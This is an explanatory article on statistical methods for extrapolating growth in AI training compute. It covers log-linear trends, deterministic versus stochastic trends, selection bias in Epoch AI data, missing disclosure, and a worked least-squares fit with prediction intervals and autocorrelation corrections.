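# Trend models and structural-break tests for extrapolating growth in AI training compute

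## What is being forecast, and the ideas the methods rest on

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models it has grown roughly exponentially for more than a decade, and forecasters who want to know how large AI models will be in 2030 usually start by extending that growth. To do this they use a trend model, which describes steady growth mathematically and specifies how individual models deviate from it. They use structural-break tests to judge whether the growth rate has changed. Economists apply both tools to series such as gross domestic product, where they often have many decades of observations. Most of the difficulty in forecasting training compute comes from the much shorter record of very large training runs.

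### Training compute and the log scale

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers handle decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed. Researchers can calculate training compute by multiplying a chip's full speed by the number of chips and the seconds they ran, then reducing the result to account for time spent below full speed.

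*Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database of AI models, includes a worked estimate of the training compute for the image model ImageGPT. The model's developers reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one NVIDIA V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed that the run achieved 30% of that, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's totals include pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a pretrained model, has its own column in the database.

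Training compute spans too wide a range to read easily on a linear chart. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶. On a linear chart one metre tall with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-3 would be 0.6 millimetres above the bottom. A logarithmic scale solves this by giving every tenfold increase, or order of magnitude, the same height.

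It also turns exponential growth into a straight line. Growth is exponential when compute is multiplied by the same number every year, and taking logarithms changes repeated multiplication into repeated addition. If C(t) is training compute at time t, in years, then

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t

where a is the starting level and b, the slope, is the number of orders of magnitude that compute gains in a year. This log-linear line is what forecasters mean by the compute trend in its simplest form.

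The same slope has three common names. The growth factor is the number by which compute is multiplied in a year. With a growth factor of 5, the slope is the logarithm of 5, or 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude, so it takes 0.30/0.70 of a year, which is 5.2 months, and a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Small differences in the factor compound quickly:

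| Growth factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time | Total growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 1,024x |
| 5x a year | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125x |
| 6x a year | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 7,776x |

### The current estimate

According to the 5 November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Frontier here means the five largest models by training compute, and the trend among them has risen about 10,000-fold over the period. This is consistent with the annual rate, since 5x a year is 0.70 orders of magnitude, and four orders of magnitude would take a little under six years. In a summary from mid-2026, Epoch AI gives the rate a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The rate depends on which models one counts, and it has changed before. According to *Compute Trends Across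 Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the doubling time fell from 17–29 months to 4–9 months when deep learning arrived around 2010.

Epoch AI estimates that, for frontier models since 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.7x a year, the length of the run 1.5x and the speed of the hardware 1.4x. Together, these factors imply that training compute grew about 3.6x a year. This is somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models lack data on different factors.

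The rate is an average over the years since 2020, and the most recent part of that period has the least data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked 62 selected AI systems, up to 12 August 2026, for public estimates of their training compute. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers do not release the trained model, 19 had no estimate, including every one released in 2026. The sample does not cover every system, but the largest training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary was Grok 4, which was by then about a year old, so it would be unwise to treat the 5x figure as a measurement of growth in 2026.

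### Shocks, intervals and tests

No AI model's training compute falls exactly on the trend line. The trend is the part of the series that a forecaster expects to continue, and a shock is the part of an observation that the trend model could not have predicted from earlier observations. For example, a company may finish a data centre early or cancel a large training run. Errors in the compute estimates also look like shocks in the data, and they can be large. Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, with 90% confidence, and cites GPT-4 as an example of the least certain grade.

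Deviations from the trend line may also be autocorrelated, meaning that they are correlated with earlier deviations. If models above the line one year tend to be followed by models above it the next, the autocorrelation is positive. There is a physical reason to expect this with compute, since hardware built for one model can be used to train later ones. Epoch AI reports, for example, that xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips to train Grok 3, and that hardware remained after the run ended. Positively autocorrelated observations partly repeat one another, so ten of them provide less information about the trend than ten independent ones. A forecaster who ignores this will report more certainty than the data justify.

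This work uses two kinds of interval, which readers often confuse. A confidence interval concerns the fitted line. Over many repeated samples, a method for computing 90% confidence intervals should capture the true growth rate nine times out of ten. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. It is wider because it has to cover both the uncertainty about the line and the scatter of individual models around it.

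A prediction interval for a single model can be much wider than the confidence interval for the trend, as Epoch AI's fit to 428 notable models shows. Notable models include highly cited and historically important systems as well as the very largest. The results table gives growth of 4.7x a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x (the headline figure on the same page is 4.4x). But in one week of May 2024, the data include OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a robotics model called Octo-Base, at 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 65,000 times less. The fitted line gives nearly the same value for both dates, so any useful prediction interval for the next notable model would have to span several orders of magnitude, even if the slope were known exactly. Frontier models scatter less because the definition excludes small models, but a prediction interval for one of them would still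 be wider than the confidence interval for the trend.

More data narrow a confidence interval. In a 2024 report on notable models, Epoch AI found an interval of 3.7x to 4.6x a year for the whole period from 2010 to May 2024, and one of 1.5x to 11.8x a year when it used only the models since February 2022. A prediction interval cannot shrink below the scatter of the individual models, however much data there is. Both kinds of interval are calculated on the assumption that the trend is a straight line, so neither includes the error that arises if it isn't.

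Analysts use statistical tests to check whether a line is the right description. A test starts from a default hypothesis, such as a constant growth rate, and the analyst rejects it if the data would be sufficiently surprising were it true. The significance level is the probability of rejecting the default when it is true, and analysts usually set it at 5%. The power of a test is the probability of rejecting the default when it is false. Power is higher when the change in growth rate is larger, when there are more observations, and when the data are less noisy.

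Costa gives an example of how little power a test can have with a small sample. The research organisation METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had issued a new version of its measurements, and seven systems had results on both versions. Costa tested whether the new results were the old ones shifted by a constant amount on a log scale, which would give the line relating them a slope of one. With seven systems and a 5% significance level, the test had 80% power only if the true slope differed from one by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would have taken roughly 31 systems. In a second comparison, of six systems on two knowledge benchmarks, the power to detect a difference as small as the one observed was 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

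These figures do not carry over directly to training compute, where the noise is different, but the sample size is similar. One record training run a year since 2010 gives fewer than twenty data points. When a test on such a series shows no significant change, the growth rate may have been constant, or the test may have been too weak to detect a change.

### Two kinds of trend

Suppose the trend line is at 10²⁶ FLOP this year and rises 5x a year, and a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the trend value. How much training compute should a forecaster expect the largest model released next year to use?

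One possibility is that the big model was an exception and next year's largest model returns to the trend line, which will have reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then. That model would use half as much compute as its predecessor. In a deterministic trend like this, observations of log compute scatter around a fixed line, and the effects of shocks die out. The other possibility is that growth continues from the new level, and next year's largest model takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is a stochastic trend, which each shock shifts permanently. Its simplest form is the random walk with drift, in which each value of log compute is the previous value plus a constant and a new shock.

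Autocorrelation blurs the picture. A series can have a deterministic trend and still take years to return to it, for example if half of the excess, in orders of magnitude, survives from one year to the next. The expected size of the largest model, in FLOP, would then develop as follows:

| Year | Line | Return at once | Slow return | Growth from the new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
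| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

The way AI companies work gives some support both to the assumption that a jump above trend fades and to the assumption that it lasts. A company can produce an unusually large model by using an unusual share of its chips for one run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article, cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of that year. No company can do that often while also serving customers and running experiments, so the excess should fade. If the company instead trained the model in a new data centre, the added capacity remains available for the next model, and the jump can last.

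A forecast for 2030 depends a good deal on whether compute follows a deterministic trend or a random walk. With a deterministic trend, the forecast starts from the trend line, and shocks in the intervening years have mostly faded by 2030. With a random walk, it starts from the latest observation, and every later shock stays in the series. Suppose shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of two. A 90% prediction interval five years ahead then extends a factor of about 3 either side of the central forecast if shocks fade within the year, and a factor of about 13 if compute follows a random walk. Neither interval includes uncertainty about the growth rate, which is substantial by itself. Five years of growth from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP leads to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 4x a year and about 4 × 10³⁰ at 6x.

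Whether the trend is deterministic or stochastic also affects how to read an apparent slowdown. For example, the largest models might fall a year behind the trend line, to a fifth of the compute it predicts. If the trend is deterministic, the shortfall is temporary, and compute has to grow about 11x a year to close it within two years. If the trend is stochastic, growth resumes at 5x a year, and every later model uses a fifth of the compute once expected. The growth rate itself may also have fallen, in which case the gap to the old line widens every year. A lasting change like this in the trend's parameters is called a structural break. One or two low observations are consistent with all three explanations.

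A similar dispute arose over GPT-5 in 2025. Transformer reported that each earlier GPT model had been about two orders of magnitude larger than the one before, but GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. One company's model does not represent the frontier, and Grok 4 set a new record for training compute that same summer. Some observers still concluded that scaling was over. Others thought it had paused because companies were waiting for data centres and had found cheaper gains in training models to reason. One forecaster, You, expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

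Extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, so the arguments for a lasting slowdown came from outside the compute series. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the model. It thought companies might still keep training compute growing at 5x for one or two more years by giving training a larger share of their chips. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, after which compute may grow more slowly unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

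## Building a compute series from published models

To fit a trend to training compute, an analyst first has to turn a list of AI models into a time series. The usual list is Epoch AI's database, which Epoch AI says covers more than 3,200 systems from 1950 onwards. The analyst has to choose which models to count, what date to give each one, and what to do about models whose compute nobody outside the company knows. The choice of which models to count can by itself move the estimated growth rate well outside its confidence interval.

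### Which models to count

The broadest common choice is to include all notable models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, collected many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important, or cost more than a million dollars to develop. A narrower choice is the running top N, which includes a model if it was among the N largest by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI uses N = 10 for the frontier models in its database and N = 5 for the growth rate of 5x a year on its dashboard. An analyst can also keep only the record-setters (N = 1), only language models, or only one company's models.

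In 2024 Epoch AI calculated growth rates under several definitions, using the same database with data to May 2024. The last column extends each rate for five years.

| Models counted | Period | Growth factor | 90% confidence interval | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, earlier definition | since 2010 | 3.7x a year | 3.4x to 4.0x | about 700x |
| Notable | since 2010 | 4.1x a year | 3.7x to 4.6x | about 1,200x |
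| Frontier, running top 10 | since 2010 | 5.3x a year | 4.9x to 5.7x | about 4,200x |
| Notable language models | since June 2017 | 9.5x a year | 7.4x to 12.2x | about 77,000x |

The two definitions of the frontier give confidence intervals that do not overlap. This can happen because each interval reflects the scatter among the models included under one definition and does not account for uncertainty about which definition to use.

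*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* used an earlier definition, which counted a model as part of the frontier if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for models published within two years of it. The researchers first picked out the large models by eye and then set the threshold to match. The resulting compute cutoff also depends on the small models, since a batch of small academic systems lowers the mean and changes the spread. Epoch AI now prefers the running top 10, which it considers less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute.

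The 9.5x rate for language models is high because they started far behind the frontier. When OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, trained with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest model in Epoch AI's table was an image classifier that had used about 480 times as much. Two years later GPT-3 was the largest model of any kind. Language models could grow faster than the frontier only until they reached it, and Epoch AI found that growth among the ten largest slowed to about 5.0x a year around mid-2020. Extending the 9.5x rate beyond that point would be a mistake.

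The size of N made little difference to the 2024 result. For every N from 5 to 20, the growth factor was between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. But that stability applies to fourteen years of data, and over a year or two N matters a great deal. The compute estimates in Epoch AI's table of 428 notable models, which ends in September 2025, give these values:

| Date | Largest model (FLOP) | Fifth largest | Tenth largest |
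|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| End of 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| End of 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| September 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |

In 2024 the record did not change, while the fifth-largest value rose 4.1x and the tenth-largest 7.8x. In 2025 the record rose tenfold, while the other two less than doubled. An analyst checking for a slowdown at the end of 2024 would have found no growth with N = 1 and rapid growth with N = 10.

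Series built from a single company's models are noisier. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for OpenAI's largest models grew 5.3x a year, with an interval of 2.5x to 10.2x. When it used only the five flagship GPT models, the estimate was 10.9x a year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x.

GPT-5 exposed another problem with using a flagship series. It used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so a series of OpenAI flagships turns downwards in 2025. The record series is unaffected, and a running top 10 excludes GPT-5 if it was too small to qualify. Whether the release counts as evidence of a decline therefore depends on how the series is defined. The largest models are also not necessarily the best. According to Transformer, Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but observers did not consider it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Forecasters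 estimating the size of the largest training run should still select models by compute. There is more reason for concern when compute is used to predict capabilities, since the most capable models may no longer be the ones that set the compute trend.

Anyone building a series must also decide which computation to include. Epoch AI's database has a separate column for fine-tuning, which covers any distinct phase of training that starts from a pretrained model. If companies move compute from pretraining to a separate stage of reinforcement learning, a series that omits that column will show slower growth even when growth in total training compute has not slowed. The totals also leave out experiments and failed runs. The 2022 dataset includes only the final training run.

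### What happens when analysts select by size

*Compute Trends* warns against fitting a regression to record-setting models. Outliers are likely to dominate such a series, and it reflects expensive efforts to push the state of the art more than the general growth of training compute. The researchers still found the records informative and used them to check their main results.

A model is more likely to count as a record if its compute is overestimated. Suppose five models used the same compute, and each estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, Epoch AI's best grade. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, the largest of the five estimates will typically be a little over twice the true value. With the worst grade, a factor of 31, it will be about eleven times the true value. If records are overestimated by a constant factor, the whole trend line rises but its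 slope doesn't change. But if companies disclose less over time and the estimates become less accurate, the overestimate grows, and the analyst will mistake part of that increase for growth in compute.

Revising a compute estimate can remove a record. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from 2017. That comparison implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's later table lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 300 times less, which would not have been a record in 2017. The largest model in the table as of the end of 2017 is Google's translation system GNMT, and GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute.

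Selecting by size also makes the observations depend on one another, because whether a model is included depends on the models before it. A record series can never fall, and one exceptionally large model excludes every later model until a larger one appears. The running top N has a milder version of this problem. A model must exceed the Nth-largest value so far to be included, so models well below the trend never appear. Standard errors from an ordinary regression don't account for this dependence.

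A top-N list may also count nearly the same training run several times. At the end of 2022, the five largest models in Epoch AI's table were Minerva, GPT-3.5, PaLM, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM. All except GPT-3.5 are versions of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The four have totals between 2.5 and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP because Epoch AI includes a base model's compute in the totals of models built on it. Together they provide little more information about the frontier than PaLM alone. When Epoch AI projects how many models will exceed a given compute threshold, it avoids this repetition by counting only models that involved a new training run.

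Selecting notable models also introduces bias. Citations take years to accumulate, so the 2022 researchers used their own judgement instead for models from 2020 onwards. Expensive models are generally large, so selecting on cost partly selects on compute. These biases matter most when they change over time. Adding the same number of obscure papers from every year would lower the fitted line without changing its slope. But obscure recent papers are easier to find than old ones, so a search for more models would tend to lower the recent end of the line.

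### Dates and compute estimates

Developers release models at irregular intervals. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra one month after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, the previous record-holder for training compute, and the next record came fourteen months later. A log-linear regression can handle uneven spacing because it requires only a date and a value for each model. Many methods for autocorrelated series require one value per period, so an analyst who wants to use them has to group the models by quarter or year.

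Even the date may be approximate. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* uses the 15th of the month when the day is unknown and 1 July when only the year is known. If compute grows 5x a year, a six-month error in the date has the same effect as a 2.2x error in compute.

The dates in the series are publication dates, and training ends earlier. A constant delay would shift the trend line without changing its slope, but a lengthening delay makes growth look slower than it was. Suppose publication dates over five years show growth of 5x a year, while the gap between training and publication lengthened by six months. The training then took place over four and a half years, so compute grew about 6x a year.

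The compute values are mostly estimates too. Apart from the chip-time method used for ImageGPT, Epoch AI's preferred approach is to count operations from the model's design. For the usual kind of language model, the formula is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed in training, counting repeats. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which makes six in all.

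For closed models N and D are usually secret, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would explain a closed model's scores. It did this for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance. Better algorithms also raise scores, and Epoch AI tries to limit the resulting error by calibrating on models of similar efficiency. But if a company has found a better training method, the estimate will still overstate the model's compute.

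Estimates for the same model can differ considerably. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gave GPT-4.5 a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵, while the table of notable models has 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much. Random errors of this size widen the confidence interval of a growth rate but do not bias the estimate if they are unrelated to the date. To account for these errors, the 2022 researchers multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 every time they resampled the data. This procedure assumes that each model's error is independent, so it would not account for a mistaken assumption about algorithmic efficiency that affected every closed model of 2024 in the same direction.

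### Missing disclosure

Missing values can change a growth rate even when every recorded value is right. Multiplying the growth rates of chip numbers, training time and hardware speed implied that compute grew 3.6x a year, below the 4.2x measured directly, because some models lacked data on one or more of these factors. When Epoch AI used only models with all three recorded, the product grew 4.3x a year and most of the difference disappeared.

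The problem is more serious at the end of the series. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and the closed 2026 models in Costa's sample had no public compute estimates. An analyst who carries the record forward from July 2025 will therefore find fourteen months without growth. With growth of 5x a year, the record would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

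The gap between records has lasted fourteen months before, from Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and it ended with a sevenfold jump in compute. But during 2024 Epoch AI published estimates for several models just below the record, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, so there was some evidence that companies were training at that scale and not far beyond it. There is no comparable evidence for 2026.

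The growth rate fitted to a broader series of notable models also falls when the biggest developers stop disclosing and others continue, because smaller models make up more and more of the recent data. Seven models come after Grok 4 in Epoch AI's table, and the largest of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about a thirty-third as much compute as Grok 4. GPT-5 came out in the same months but is not in the table.

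Other evidence gives reason to doubt that the record has really stayed flat. The largest known data centre on Epoch AI's dashboard, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, compared with just over 100,000 chips in the cluster used for Grok 3. This capacity would allow much larger runs, although it does not prove that anyone has completed one. A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guessed that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute for pretraining, or slightly more, plus reinforcement learning on a similar scale. Given Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, pretraining alone would come to between 2 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the total could exceed Grok 4's. The guess is far too weak to enter as a data point, but it shows that a new record could easily be missing from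 the database.

Partial information may help when a model has no compute estimate. For example, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and some regression methods can use the bound instead of discarding the model. Since September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has also provided estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. An analyst could use these to estimate how large a run each company could carry out, but would have to guess how much of its capacity a company puts into a single run.

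Until better estimates appear, the safest treatment is to end the series at the last period with reasonable disclosure and leave 2026 blank. Repeating last year's record for 2026 would make missing data look like a slowdown.

### The worked example

The worked example uses the largest published estimate at the end of each year from 2020 to 2025. The values come from Epoch AI's table, and the last column is the change in orders of magnitude.

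| Year-end | Largest model | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 | – |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B (Google) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.30 | +0.81 |
| 2022 | Minerva (Google) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 24.43 | +0.13 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 | +1.27 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 | 0.00 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 26.70 | +1.00 |

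Compute rose about 1,600-fold in five years, but very unevenly. This is a record series and has all the faults of one, but a reader can check every calculation by hand.

Some of the unevenness comes from how the series is built. If Google had announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra a month later than 6 December 2023, the 2023 value would have been GPT-4 Turbo's 2.2 × 10²⁵, and the changes for 2023 and 2024 would have been 0.91 and 0.36 instead of 1.27 and zero. The weak growth in 2022 is also uncertain because it depends on the estimate for FLAN 137B. Without that model, the 2021 record would be Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, at 1.0 × 10²⁴, and the changes for 2021 and 2022 would be 0.51 and 0.43. Epoch AI's 2024 report described Megatron-Turing NLG as record-breaking, but the later table shows that FLAN 137B came out five weeks before it with more than twice the compute.

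The amount of data behind a trend is easy to overstate. Epoch AI's fit uses 428 models, but they cover only about fifteen years, and a chip shortage or a surge of investment can affect many models at once. More models from the same year help measure that year's level but do little to show how it changes from year to year. Since 2020 there are six year-end values, from five different models, and five annual changes, one of which is zero.

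More frequent sampling does not help much. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates by month and cautions that recent values may be revised. A monthly series of this kind from GPT-3's release in May 2020 to August 2026 has 76 points but only ten different values, assuming no estimate since has exceeded the largest in Epoch AI's table.

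## Fitting a fixed trend line

The simplest forecast assumes a deterministic trend. If y is the log₁₀ of training compute and t is the date in years, the model is

y_t = a + b·t + u_t

where a + b·t is the fixed line and u_t is the deviation from it at time t. The deviations have to be stationary. This means that they average zero, that their spread stays the same over the years, and that the correlation between two of them depends only on how far apart in time they are.

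### The line and its forecast error

Least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the observations. Its slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the mean date and ȳ is the mean of log compute. The line passes through the point (t̄, ȳ), and the observations furthest from the mean date have the most influence on its slope.

The remaining distances are called residuals. To calculate their typical size, s, we divide the sum of their squares by n − 2, where n is the number of observations, and take the square root. The divisor is n − 2 because fitting a and b uses two observations' worth of information.

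The forecast for a future date t_f is the height of the line at that date, and its standard error is

s · √(1 + 1/n + (t_f − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* multiplies this by a value from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom to form a prediction interval. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the future observation, the 1/n for the error in the line's height at the mean date, and the last term for the error in the slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the mean date because an error in the slope shifts the line by an amount proportional to that distance. Massey University's *Prediction in Simple Linear Regression* gives the formula without the 1, which is the standard error of the line itself and is used for a confidence interval.

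### The fit to the worked example

The six year-end records from 2020 to 2025 have a mean date of mid-2023. Measuring time, x, from that date makes the arithmetic short enough to do by hand.

| Year-end | x | y | x·y | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.5 | 23.49 | −58.725 | 23.52 | −0.03 |
| 2021 | −1.5 | 24.30 | −36.450 | 24.13 | +0.17 |
| 2022 | −0.5 | 24.43 | −12.215 | 24.75 | −0.32 |
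| 2023 | 0.5 | 25.70 | 12.850 | 25.36 | +0.34 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 25.70 | 38.550 | 25.98 | −0.28 |
| 2025 | 2.5 | 26.70 | 66.750 | 26.59 | +0.11 |

The x·y column sums to 10.76 and the squares of x sum to 17.5, so the slope is 10.76/17.5 = 0.615 orders of magnitude a year, or growth of 4.1x a year. The mean of y is 25.05, so the line is y = 25.05 + 0.615x. The squared residuals sum to 0.332. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives s = 0.29, so a typical record is about a factor of 1.9 away from the line.

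The standard error of the slope is s/√17.5, or 0.069. With four degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.13, compared with 1.64 for a large sample. The resulting interval for the growth rate is 2.9x to 5.8x a year, and Epoch AI's 5x is well inside it.

The forecasts follow from the same few numbers. The three middle columns of the next table show the terms under the root.

| Year-end | Central forecast (FLOP) | Scatter | Level | Slope | 90% prediction interval (FLOP) |
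|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 2028 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 1 | 0.17 | 1.73 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ to 3.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030 | 4.6 × 10²⁹ | 1 | 0.17 | 3.21 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ to 8.9 × 10³⁰ |

The interval for the end of 2030 extends 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 19, either side of the central forecast. Uncertainty in the slope accounts for almost three quarters of the forecast variance at that date. For 2026, the scatter of the record contributes more than uncertainty in the slope.

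Date accounts for 95% of the variance in log compute, but this is weak support for the fixed-trend model. A straight line accounts for most of the variance in almost any series that has grown a lot, including one with a stochastic trend.

The lower end of the 2026 interval also shows that the model doesn't quite suit the data. It is below Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a record cannot fall unless somebody revises the estimate behind it. The fitted model gives a probability of about 13% to a 2026 record below that value.

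With so few points, small changes to the data change the results substantially. Leaving out FLAN 137B and using ERNIE 3.0 Titan for 2021 raises the growth factor to 4.4x and the 2030 forecast to 6.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If Google had announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra a month later, the residuals would have been smaller, and the interval for 2030 would extend a factor of 10 on either side of the forecast instead of 19. Four degrees of freedom are too few to measure the scatter well, so the narrower interval would not mean that the size of training runs in 2030 was more predictable.

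Errors in the compute estimates also affect the fit. Epoch AI infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the inferred values were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This exceeds the typical residual in the worked example, so measurement error could account for all of the scatter around the line. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra rests partly on this method and supplies two of the six observations. If that estimate were 2.2 times too high, Gemini would still hold the 2023 record, but the 2024 record would be 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for Llama 3.1-405B. The corrected growth factor would then be 3.9x and the 2030 forecast 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

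### When deviations are correlated

The formulas above assume that each deviation is independent of the others. The usual way to relax this is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which a fraction r of each deviation carries over to the next year:

u_t = r·u_(t−1) + e_t

Here e_t is a new shock, and the reuse of hardware makes a positive r plausible for compute. The fitted line is still right on average, but less certain. A common approximation for the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would measure the mean level equally well, is

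n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

If half of each deviation from the trend carries over to the next observation, r is 0.5 and the effective sample size is a third of the actual one. Fifteen annual observations then carry as much information as five independent ones, and six carry as much as two, which is enough to fit a line but not to estimate its error.

The formula is only a rough guide for a slope. It multiplies standard errors by 1.7, while an exact calculation for six evenly spaced points gives about 1.6. Most of that correction is needed because a fitted line follows slow swings in the data, which makes the residuals too small. With r at 0.5, the squared residuals would understate the variance of the true deviations by about 43% on average. Allowing for both effects widens the 2030 interval in the worked example from ±1.3 to roughly ±2 orders of magnitude.

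Six observations are far too few to estimate r from the data instead of assuming it. The residuals in the worked example change sign every year and give an estimate of −0.87, which would make the formula treat six observations as equivalent to 86 independent ones. Part of the problem is that residuals around a fitted line have to cancel out, which pushes the estimate of r downwards. When the deviations are independent, the estimate averages −0.33 with six evenly spaced points and −0.13 with fifteen. Even with fifteen, its sampling error is about 0.5 in either direction.

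This undermines the standard remedies. Generalised least squares refits the line with weights that allow for the correlation. In the worked example, assuming r = 0.5 changes the growth factor only from 4.1x to 4.3x. Even if that value were correct, the variance of the slope would be only about 5% lower than with ordinary least squares. The main benefit is a more accurate standard error, but that depends on a value of r that cannot be obtained from the data.

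Robust standard errors keep the original line and estimate the effect of correlation from the residuals. The economists Whitney Newey and Kenneth West developed the best-known version for time series. Applied to the worked example with a lag of one year and no small-sample correction, it reduces the standard error of the slope from 0.069 to 0.023. The 90% interval for growth narrows to 3.7x to 4.6x because the method treats the alternating residuals as evidence of real negative correlation in the errors. Reporting that interval as the cautious choice would make the forecast look three times as precise as the ordinary formula does.

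A block bootstrap builds artificial series by resampling runs of consecutive residuals, which preserves the correlation within each run. Six residuals make three blocks of two, which can produce only 27 different series, three of which repeat a single block throughout. Fifteen residuals in blocks of three give 3,125 series, but all of them come from the same five blocks. If the sample contains no long swing away from the trend, none of the artificial series will contain one either.

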